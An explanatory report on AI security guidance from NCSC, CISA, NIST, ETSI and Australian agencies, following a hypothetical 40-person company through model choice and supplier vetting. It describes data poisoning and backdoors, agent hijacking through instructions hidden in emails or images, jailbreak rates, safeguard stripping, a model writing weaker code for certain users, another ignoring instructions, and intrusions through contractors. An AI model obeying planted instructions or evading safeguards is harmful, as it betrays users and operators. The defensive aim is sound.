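# Securing AI development: what voluntary guidance asks about suppliers, models, data and the development environment

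## What the guidance is, who wrote it and whom it addresses

Securing AI development means protecting an AI system's data, models, software and computers from corruption and theft while people are building it. Since 2023 cyber security agencies and standards bodies have published voluntary guidance on how to do this. Much of it repeats older advice for ordinary software, such as controlling access, vetting suppliers and keeping records. The agencies wrote separate documents for AI because systems that learn from data have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks.

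### What an AI system consists of, and where it is weak

Ordinary software consists of instructions that one programmer wrote and another can read. The central part of an AI system is a model, a very large mathematical formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A program sets the weights during training. It repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Few developers train a model from scratch. Many take one that someone else has trained and train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A model is open-weight if its original developer lets anyone download the weights. An AI system also includes ordinary software, hardware and cloud services. Whatever the developer takes from others, including data and models, makes up the AI supply chain.

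Because the training examples determine the weights, whoever controls the examples has some control over the system. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the earliest of the documents discussed here, note in passing that "training data defines system behaviour". An attacker who slips malicious examples into the training set (data poisoning) does not need to change the code. The attack may make the model worse, or it may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that a model with a backdoor performs normally when the trigger is absent, and that poisoned data is hard to spot in a large dataset. Reading the source code does not reveal the fault, because it is in the weights.

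The weights are also worth stealing. They are the product of all the money and effort that went into training, and anyone with access to the files can copy them and run the model. According to NCSC and CISA, an attacker may even be able to reconstruct some of the training data from the weights, and can try to steal either the model or the data indirectly by sending the model many queries and studying the answers.

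The file that contains a model can also be a security risk. Developers pack a model into a file to store or share it, which is called serialisation, and some file formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers. Opening such a file can run those instructions on the downloader's computer, so NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code, and to scan and isolate them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms, whose security checks did not flag them.

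### The documents in order

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their guidelines (the "2023 Guidelines") in November 2023. CISA counted 23 organisations that put their names to the text. They come from 18 countries, including Japan, Nigeria, Chile and Israel. The UK government sometimes refers to 19 international partners, which excludes the four British and American bodies. Seventeen companies and research groups also contributed, including some of the firms with the most to protect, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

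The 2023 Guidelines cover every kind of machine learning, from spam filters to large language models, but not systems that follow hand-written rules. NCSC and CISA argue that people who use an AI component can seldom see or judge its risks, so its provider should be responsible for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting.

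In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which it numbers SP 800-218A. "Dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models that could serve harmful ends as well as useful ones, so the title suggests a narrower scope than that of the 2023 Guidelines. The document is a "community profile" of NIST's existing Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a general set of practices for software producers. It adapts the framework to one field and does not replace it, so a software team that already organises its work around the SSDF can add the AI practices without starting again.

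The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (the "UK Code") on 31 January 2025. According to the AI Standards Hub, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed it with input from the NCSC. The UK Code turned the 2023 Guidelines' broad advice into 13 principles with numbered provisions, and named who should carry out each one. The government held a consultation from May to August 2024, in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. These figures reflect the views of people who chose to reply and don't measure whether the Code's provisions work. In its response to the consultation, the government said it had added a principle on the end of a system's life, covering what happens to models and training data when an owner retires or transfers them, and a new role, the data custodian.

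The government always meant the Code to become an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations (ETSI, 2026). ETSI published a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The European Standard, formally titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), changed little of the UK Code's content but gave it much greater standing, although it is still not law. National standards organisations voted to approve it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports, and ETSI gave 30 September 2026 as the date for publishing or endorsing it nationally and withdrawing any conflicting national standard.

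Australia's guidance is narrower and more practical. The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and an expanded edition on 5 March 2026 (the "2026 supply-chain guidance"), with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It covers the supply chain component by component and gives a question to ask the supplier about each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the centre's summary of the changes, lists the March edition's additions, mainly advice to quarantine and test outside data before it enters internal systems and to test whether a model performs as expected.

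On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order defines SI by the definition of AI already in the US Code, and Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that it left existing legal definitions alone for now. So when the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced guidance in October on incidents in "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", it meant AI in the ordinary sense, not a hypothetical machine that outthinks every human. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the same departments.

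### Has the UK Code caught up with the European Standard?

When it published the Code, the UK government promised to update it to match whatever ETSI adopted. There is no sign that it has. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected the update "soon". As of May 2026 the government's page for the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed only the January 2025 publication and still carried the promise. In July 2026 DSIT's cyber security team moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. None of the seven headings in DSIT's September newsletter, *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), concerns the Code.

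The delay probably matters little to developers, because those who have followed the UK Code's development principles would have almost nothing new to do under the European Standard, EN 304 223. The two documents match almost word for word on development. ETSI renumbered the provisions, added ongoing maintenance to the system operator's job, and noted how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

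### Where development sits in the life cycle

The documents divide the life of an AI system into phases differently. NCSC and CISA use four: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The UK government and ETSI add a fifth for the end of life. The documents differ more in what they include in each phase than in the number of phases.

| Task | 2023 Guidelines | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
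| Choosing a model | Design | Design |
| Vetting suppliers | Design and development | Design and development |
| Checking and cleaning data | Design | Development |
| Keeping track of assets | Development | Development |
| Securing infrastructure | Deployment | Development |
| Testing security before release | Deployment | Development |

"Assets" here means anything of value to the developer or an attacker, including models, data, prompts, documentation, logs and test results. "Infrastructure" means the computers, accounts and networks people use to train and run the model.

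The secure development chapter of the 2023 Guidelines covers supply chains, assets, documentation and technical debt (shortcuts that take more work to fix later). Advice on locking down the training machines is in the deployment chapter, although NCSC and CISA write there that access controls belong "in research and development as well as deployment". ETSI's arrangement is the better guide to timing because it places infrastructure under development. ETSI tells developers to create dedicated environments for that work, with least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

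### Who has to do what

The 2023 Guidelines work with two parties, a provider and a user, although NCSC and CISA concede that this split fits fewer and fewer cases. The UK Code and EN 304 223 use finer roles, and three of them matter for development:

- A **developer** is any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. Fine-tuning someone else's model is enough.
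- A **system operator** is a business or organisation responsible for deploying a model or system within its own infrastructure. The term also covers contractors who do this for others.
- A **data custodian** controls the permissions for data that a model or system needs, and the integrity of that data. Whoever sets the policies for using the data counts as well, and one system can have several custodians.

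One organisation can hold all of these roles. Each principle is labelled with the roles to which it mainly applies, but the labels are rough. For example, the principle on supply chains is labelled "Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians", yet none of its provisions assigns a task to data custodians.

According to the UK Code's table of examples, a vendor that offers or sells models but does not develop or deploy them is unlikely to be in scope. The government refers such vendors to its general codes on software and governance instead. The UK government and ETSI also exempt academics who create and test AI systems only for research, if nobody will deploy the result. This exemption is narrow. It does not mention company laboratories, and it fits badly when a university publishes weights that others then put into products.

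### "Shall" in a voluntary text

The UK Code is voluntary, but it often uses the word "shall". The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", "should" as a recommendation, and "may" as marking something that is possible. A developer can ignore the Code, but one who claims to follow it has to meet every applicable requirement and can decline recommendations. ETSI keeps the distinction and bans "must" from its standards except in direct quotation.

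The documentation provisions show how the grades work. Developers who use public training data *shall* document where it came from and how they obtained it. The record *should* include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. Developers *should* also keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a model. They *may* show that log to operators and users (ETSI uses "can" instead of "may").

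A "shall" provision can still leave developers much to decide. Where weights or training data could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", but the provision does not define what is proportionate. Developers also shall release cryptographic hashes for model components they pass to others, and an outsider can check in minutes whether they have published them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The 2023 Guidelines and the 2026 supply-chain guidance do not grade their advice with terms such as "shall". NCSC and CISA mostly describe a well-run organisation in the second person ("You know where your assets reside") and leave readers to judge whether the description fits them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment.

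### A company to follow through the tasks

A hypothetical company of 40 people wants a model to draft replies to its customers. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The company then fine-tunes the model on 200,000 messages from its customer support archive, many of which contain names, addresses and complaints.

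Under the UK Code and EN 304 223, this company is a developer because it adapts a model, a system operator because it runs the result, and a data custodian because it decides who may use the messages. The research exemption does not apply because the company intends to deploy the system. Not every agency wrote its guidance for such a firm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre labels its guidance as content for government and for large organisations and infrastructure, whereas the UK government commissioned an implementation guide for its Code partly to help small and medium-sized firms.

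Company size also matters because some provisions rely on one role checking another. For instance, developers should verify that the system contains the security controls that the data custodian specified. In a company of 40, the same engineer may well hold both roles and would then be checking their own work.

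## Choosing a model: train, adapt or rent

Before choosing a model, a developer has to decide whether the task needs one. NCSC and CISA expect the developer to be "confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI". ETSI says that anyone deciding whether to create an AI system shall document the problem they want to solve, the security risks that AI would bring and how they would reduce those risks. A developer with its own data custodian shall include that person in the discussion.

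Neither document gives a test for when AI is the wrong tool. Suppose, for example, that half the messages the 40-person company receives ask where a parcel is. An ordinary program could answer those by looking up the order number and filling in a fixed reply. It has no weights to poison or steal, and nothing a customer writes can change what it does. The company would need a model only for the other half.

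### What each route leaves the developer to trust

NCSC and CISA list three ways to get a model: train a new one, use an existing one (with or without fine-tuning), or use a provider's model through an API. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so the developer in effect rents a model that runs on the provider's computers. NCSC and CISA ask only that the choice suit the developer's requirements, and they do not rank the three options.

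A developer that trains its own model chooses the data, the design and the timing of every change. Its data can stay on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But it still has to trust the makers of its chips and software libraries, and the sources of any public text it collects. It also has to find and fix the model's faults itself. A model that writes fluent replies has to learn from far more text than a small company owns, so training from scratch is more realistic for narrow jobs, such as sorting messages by topic.

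Adapting an open-weight model lets the developer control which version it uses, where the model runs and what the model learns in fine-tuning. The developer can also keep customer data on its own premises. But it has to trust the original training, because it cannot tell from the weights whether someone planted a backdoor. The supplier cannot alter or recall a copy the developer already holds, but it can stop releasing new versions or attach a stricter licence to the next one. Governments can also cut off supply. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations under trade restrictions, while Beijing was weighing export restrictions that could cover open-weight models.

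A developer that rents a model controls only what it sends and how it uses the answers. It trusts the provider with the model, the computers and the data. NCSC and CISA advise controls on what leaves the organisation, such as making users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. These checks work when an employee types a question, but a developer whose program automatically forwards every customer email would need software that removes names and addresses first.

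Rented models can also change while a product depends on them. ETSI says that model developers should help system operators evaluate changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. A versioned API lets the customer's program keep using one fixed version until the provider retires it. ETSI only recommends such help, so a provider need not offer it. A provider can also withdraw a model at short notice. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that the company suspended Fable 5. NCSC and CISA tell developers of mission-critical systems to be ready to switch to an alternative. In practice, this means keeping a second model available and running the same tests on it.

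Some companies rent an open-weight model from an independent host. They still send their data to an outside company, but if they have a dispute with the host, they can run the same model elsewhere.

### The selection factors

NCSC and CISA list six considerations for choosing a model. The first is complexity, meaning the model's architecture and number of parameters. They note that it affects how much training data the model needs and how well it copes with changes in its input. A model that needs more data usually draws on more sources, and an attacker could plant poisoned examples in any of them. A model that copes badly with unfamiliar input is easier for an attacker to fool.

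Fit is how well the model suits the job, or how easily developers can adapt it. A poor fit causes security problems indirectly, because developers tend to compensate with extra tools, plug-ins and outside services, all of which need protecting.

Interpretability is how well people can explain the model's outputs. NCSC and CISA mention its use in debugging, audit and regulatory compliance. It also helps after a suspected attack, when someone must work out whether a strange output came from a malicious message, a poisoned example or an ordinary mistake.

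For training data, the list covers size, integrity, quality, sensitivity, age, relevance and diversity. Sensitivity matters most to a company with a support archive, because a model can repeat its training data and may put one customer's address in a reply to another. Low integrity means someone may have tampered with the data. If the data is not diverse enough, the model handles some kinds of input badly, and an attacker can look for them.

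Developers can harden a model in several ways. In adversarial training, they show it examples of attacks together with the right response. Regularisation discourages the model from fitting its training examples too closely, which also makes it less likely to memorise them. Privacy-enhancing techniques include adding random noise during training so that no single record leaves a clear trace in the weights.

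Provenance is the record of where the model, its data and its tools came from. Nobody can test every possible trigger for a backdoor, so a developer has to rely partly on knowing who made the model and how. That can be hard to establish. In a joint advisory of September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training their models on answers extracted from American models. If the agencies are right, the training data for those six developers' models includes material taken in breach of the terms of use.

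Hardening a model can make it fit its task less well. The 40-person company wants its model to learn the details of its products and refund rules from old messages without retaining information about the customers who wrote them. Noise that hides a customer's complaint also obscures a refund rule that appears only twice. Removing names before training helps, but an unusual complaint can still identify someone. NCSC and CISA leave developers to decide such trade-offs using a threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how.

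### What a simpler model gives up

Interpretability and fit conflict more often. NCSC and CISA write that there "may be benefits" to simpler, more transparent models over large ones that are hard to interpret. "Simpler" can mean two things, and the arguments for each are different.

A model can be simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a result. For example, the company could train a small model that only picks one of 50 approved replies. Even if an incoming email is designed to manipulate the model, the worst result is the wrong approved reply, and the model cannot leak an address because it doesn't write any text. This makes the system more secure, but it cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw.

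"Simpler" can also mean a smaller language model, for which measurements exist. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group within NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller, slightly older GPT-5.4 mini for comparison (CAISI, 2026).

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 87% |
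| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 73% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 41% |
| Hard computer-security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI also combined its tests into one score, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 17 times as high. The smaller model does modestly worse on some tasks and severely worse on others. Drafting a polite reply about a refund is probably one of the easier tasks, but CAISI did not test anything like it, so the company would have to test both sizes of model on its own old messages.

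The smaller model gives little security in return, since nobody can read its reasoning from its weights either. Its main advantage is that a small company can afford to run it in-house. So the advice is sound for models whose reasoning people can follow, but much less so for language models that are merely small.

The same evaluation shows why a developer should not rely on a supplier's scores. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed like one released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, which CAISI had fixed in advance and which included some that were not public. ETSI requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

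### Functions the system does not need

A model can also do more than the task requires. Under provision 5.1.3-1.2 of EN 304 223, developers shall manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities" where the extra functions increase risk. ETSI's example is a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of input such as text, images and sound, in a system that uses only one.

Suppose the company's drafting tool needs only text, but the model also accepts images and the email system passes attachments to it. An attacker can write instructions in an image. A filter that scans the email's text will miss them, and the model may follow them. The project team may not have thought about images, since the product has no image feature.

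ETSI asks developers to manage this risk but does not require them to remove it. The simplest solution is to choose a text-only model. If the best available model is multimodal, the developer can block every other input before it reaches the model, but this protection fails if someone later re-enables attachments. The same reasoning applies to a model that can call other programs. A drafting tool does not need to issue refunds, for example, and ETSI separately requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems go no further than its function needs.

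ETSI does not quantify how much risk an unused function adds. The provision rests on the general security principle that every additional entry point needs to be secured. That principle seems sound here, especially since a text-only product loses nothing by blocking images.

### How much models differ in security

For a system that reads messages from strangers, the most relevant test is for agent hijacking. An agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by opening files or sending email. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. If an agent reads a support inbox, anyone who can email that address can try this.

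CAISI published its first large comparison in September 2025, covering three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which users word a request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

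The gap was much narrower for a newer Chinese model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers built a mock office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted attacks in all three. They took 31 publicly known attacks, used a separate set of trials to choose the best one for each situation, and measured how often it worked. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated test is more informative because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, but it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack.

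These comparisons reflect how CAISI ran the models as well as the models themselves. It ran the American models with their providers' extra safeguards switched on, as a paying customer would get them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards, as a company hosting its own copy might. Some of the American lead may therefore come from filters around the models, and a company that adapts an open-weight model could add its own filters.

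The figures also show that country of origin is a poor guide to choosing a model. CAISI found clear differences among Chinese models, and so did testers in China. In July 2025 the Chinese institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT put four in its two lowest risk categories and nine in the medium one. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a buyer cannot use them to pick a model.

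A good result for one version of a model may not carry over to the next. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular had tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found that it repeatedly ignored instructions. Irregular also found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, but this shows what an attacker could do with the model, not whether a company can use it safely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers attacks that a model can carry out, and does not test how easily outsiders can hijack it.

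Some faults appear only under particular conditions. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when researchers told the model it was writing an application for a US defence contractor. It is unclear from the percentage alone whether someone planted this behaviour or the model picked it up from patterns in its training data. Either way, a developer who tests with neutral prompts would miss it, so the tests should include the company's real name, country and line of business. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 describe no search for backdoors. The centre, since renamed, now lists such searches among its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

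### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report warning American companies about Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had studied three companies that use these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor programming tool, on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

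Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems, as the chairs accept. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap". The price advantage is fairly new and depends on the task. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less. By spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. American open-weight models are the obvious substitute, but the best of them came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

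The chairs' main argument is about dependence. They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs also say that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a file of weights on an American server keeps working without its maker's help. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

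The chairs have better support for their claim that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere disclosed that it had used Kimi only after releasing Composer 2. Until then, its customers could not take the model's origin into account. The same problem can arise with a model from any country, and the chairs' proposed provenance standard and AI bill of materials would help regardless of where the model came from.

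They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars and use it for cyberattacks. This danger is serious but has little to do with adoption, because an attacker can download the model whether or not Airbnb uses it.

*Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The newspaper is not neutral, but the point about costs follows from the chairs' own account of why companies adopt the models. European Union agencies are taking a more cautious path between adopting Chinese models and banning them by evaluating them on secure infrastructure (Ofonagoro, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

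Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This is a recommendation and not yet law. A developer that sells to the US government should take it seriously now because an embedded model can take a long time to replace. For other developers, the case against a particular Chinese model depends on how it performs in tests and how much its maker discloses.

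### The 40-person company decides

| | Train | Adapt an open-weight model | Rent over an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls | Data, design, every update | Fine-tuning, version, hosting, filters | Prompts, and the use of the answers |
| Company must trust | Data sources, software, hardware | The same, plus the original training | The provider, for almost everything |
| Customer data | Can stay inside | Can stay inside | Leaves with every request |
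| Supplier changes or withdraws the model | No effect | Existing copy still works; new versions may stop | Replies may change or stop |
| Main obstacle | Too little data and money | Staff must run and secure it | Names and complaints go to an outsider |

The company can't feasibly train its own model, so the choice is between adapting and renting. That choice depends on the support archive, because fine-tuning a provider's model would mean giving the provider customers' old messages and then every new email. With an open-weight model, the company can keep all of them on a server it controls.

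The company should pick a text-only model, keep to one version and not let it send email or issue refunds. Before relying on it, staff should plant hidden instructions in a few hundred old messages and count how often the model follows them. They should repeat the test with every new version. An employee reads each draft before it goes out, which limits the damage from a successful attack. If the company has to take the model offline, staff can write the replies themselves, as they did before.

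Renting can be a reasonable choice. The closed American models withstood CAISI's automated attacks the longest, and their providers maintain the safeguards. If nobody at the company can keep a server patched and watch its logs, renting a model through a versioned API, with software that removes names and addresses before any data leaves the company, would probably be safer than keeping the whole archive on a neglected server.

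## Vetting suppliers of models, data and services

The 40-person company adapts an open-weight model, so it doesn't depend on one AI provider for everything. It still relies on the model's maker, the developers of the software that runs the model, the vendor of its support-desk program and the contractor who looks after its server. Due diligence means checking suppliers like these before trusting them with anything important. The company lists its suppliers, ranks them by the harm their failure would cause, questions those near the top and asks them for evidence. It then writes the important promises into contracts, arranges a fallback and repeats the process when something changes.

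### What the European Standard requires, and of whom

Two provisions of EN 304 223 require due diligence from developers and system operators. Under provision 5.1.2-4, those who use an external component shall assess its AI-specific security risks and carry out due diligence, in line with their existing process for software. Under 5.1.2-7, those who work with an external provider shall carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider also follows the standard. Because "should" marks a recommendation, they can still use a provider that does not follow it.

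ETSI does not specify how thorough the assessment must be. Tying it to existing software processes saves work for a company that has good ones, but a company whose engineers install whatever they find online has no process to extend.

Provision 5.2.3-2 covers models and components that are not well documented or secured. A system operator that uses or adapts one shall be able to justify the decision in writing, for example by showing that nobody else supplies it. Under the sub-provisions, both developers and system operators shall assess the risk and have mitigating controls, and system operators shall share the documentation with end-users. A firm that adapts a poorly documented model for others to deploy therefore does not have to justify its decision in writing. This is odd, because that firm probably knows best where the gaps are.

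The 40-person company holds both roles, so it has to do all of this. It can't easily argue that there was no other supplier, since several makers offer open-weight models of a similar size. A better justification, which would fit on half a page, is that the maker has not disclosed its training data, but the model did best in the company's own tests, an employee reads every draft, and the model cannot send anything. ETSI does not define "well-documented", so the company could skip the justification by declaring the maker's documentation good enough, but this would save very little time.

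### Listing and ranking suppliers

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand NCSC's copy of the 2026 supply-chain guidance, divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The agencies want organisations to identify manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Invoices are a good place to start, but free models and software libraries don't come with invoices, so engineers have to list the ones they have downloaded.

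When ranking suppliers, the agencies give priority to those responsible for critical security functions, such as handling logins. They also suggest considering the sensitivity of the data, the technical threats and the supplier's ownership. Ownership matters because whoever controls a supplier can influence how its product behaves, and control can change hands. A supplier's price is a poor guide to the harm it could do. For a small company, it is probably enough to record what data each supplier holds, what it can change and how long the company could manage without it.

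### How suppliers exposed OpenAI and Anthropic

A breach at a supplier that has little to do with AI can still expose an AI developer's customer data. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website for its API. According to CyberInsider's *OpenAI discloses API user data breach via third party Mixpanel*, Mixpanel's chief executive traced the breach to fraudulent text messages sent on 8 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel noticed the next day that an attacker had exported customer data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after the discovery.

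The dataset included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, which are useful for writing convincing phishing emails. It contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first described the victims as API users, then clarified in December that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had sent help-centre tickets. It stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its other vendors and raised security requirements for all of them. OpenAI could probably have prevented much of the harm by sending less data, since an analytics company doesn't need names to count visits.

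In April 2026, members of a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). They reportedly used the credentials of a forum member who worked for an evaluation contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity had gone further or affected its own systems. Even if the activity went no further, a login at a contractor was enough to get around Anthropic's limit on who could use the model.

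The third case is disputed. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Anthropic pays outside researchers to look for such weaknesses, and Cathedral was working under that programme.

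Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

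Both companies have an interest in how serious this looks, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust its security. The security executive Alex Stamos reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

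Cathedral's findings do not show that an attacker could have reached the weights. But "limited" fits the number of systems the agents entered better than the value of what they found, because internal messages about advanced models would interest a rival or a foreign government. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, which suggests that the suppliers were the easier way in.

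### What to ask each kind of supplier

The table paraphrases all the key questions that New Zealand's NCSC and its partners ask. Its last column lists evidence that would help answer them, drawn mostly from the measures the agencies recommend.

| Component | Key questions | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where do you get training data, and how do you keep it accurate and unbiased? How do you make sure nobody has tampered with it? How do you limit the damage if it is exposed? | Named sources, collection methods, a record of changes |
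| Models | How do you verify a saved model? How do you make sure nobody has altered it or hidden malware in it? How do you make it withstand unusual inputs? | Hashes, a file format that cannot run code, tests of this exact version |
| Software | How do you make sure that libraries and other dependencies do not add vulnerabilities? | A list of components (SBOM), a history of security fixes |
| Infrastructure and hardware | How do you minimise the number of places an attacker could get in? | Signed drivers and firmware, a separate network for administration |
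| Third-party services | How do you avoid risk from another company's poor security habits? | An audit report, a list of subcontractors with access |

Seven of the agencies' ten sets of questions concern data and models, and only one concerns third-party services. That balance suits guidance on what is specific to AI, and the agencies refer readers to their general advice for the rest. But a developer that worked only from these questions would spend most of its time on data and models, while the attackers in all three cases came in through services. The developer should also ask service suppliers more direct questions, such as which of their employees and subcontractors can read its data, whether all of those people need a second factor to log in, how soon the supplier will report a breach, and whether the developer can cut off the supplier's access itself.

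Questions that begin "How do you make sure" also make it easy for a supplier to answer with reassurances. It can describe an excellent process that it seldom follows. That is harder to do when the buyer asks for a document, a date or a name.

### What the evidence is worth

A questionnaire shows what a supplier is willing to put in writing. It takes little effort to send, and a refusal to answer is informative. But it can't reveal problems the supplier doesn't know about, and the person filling it in may work in sales and lack the technical knowledge to answer accurately.

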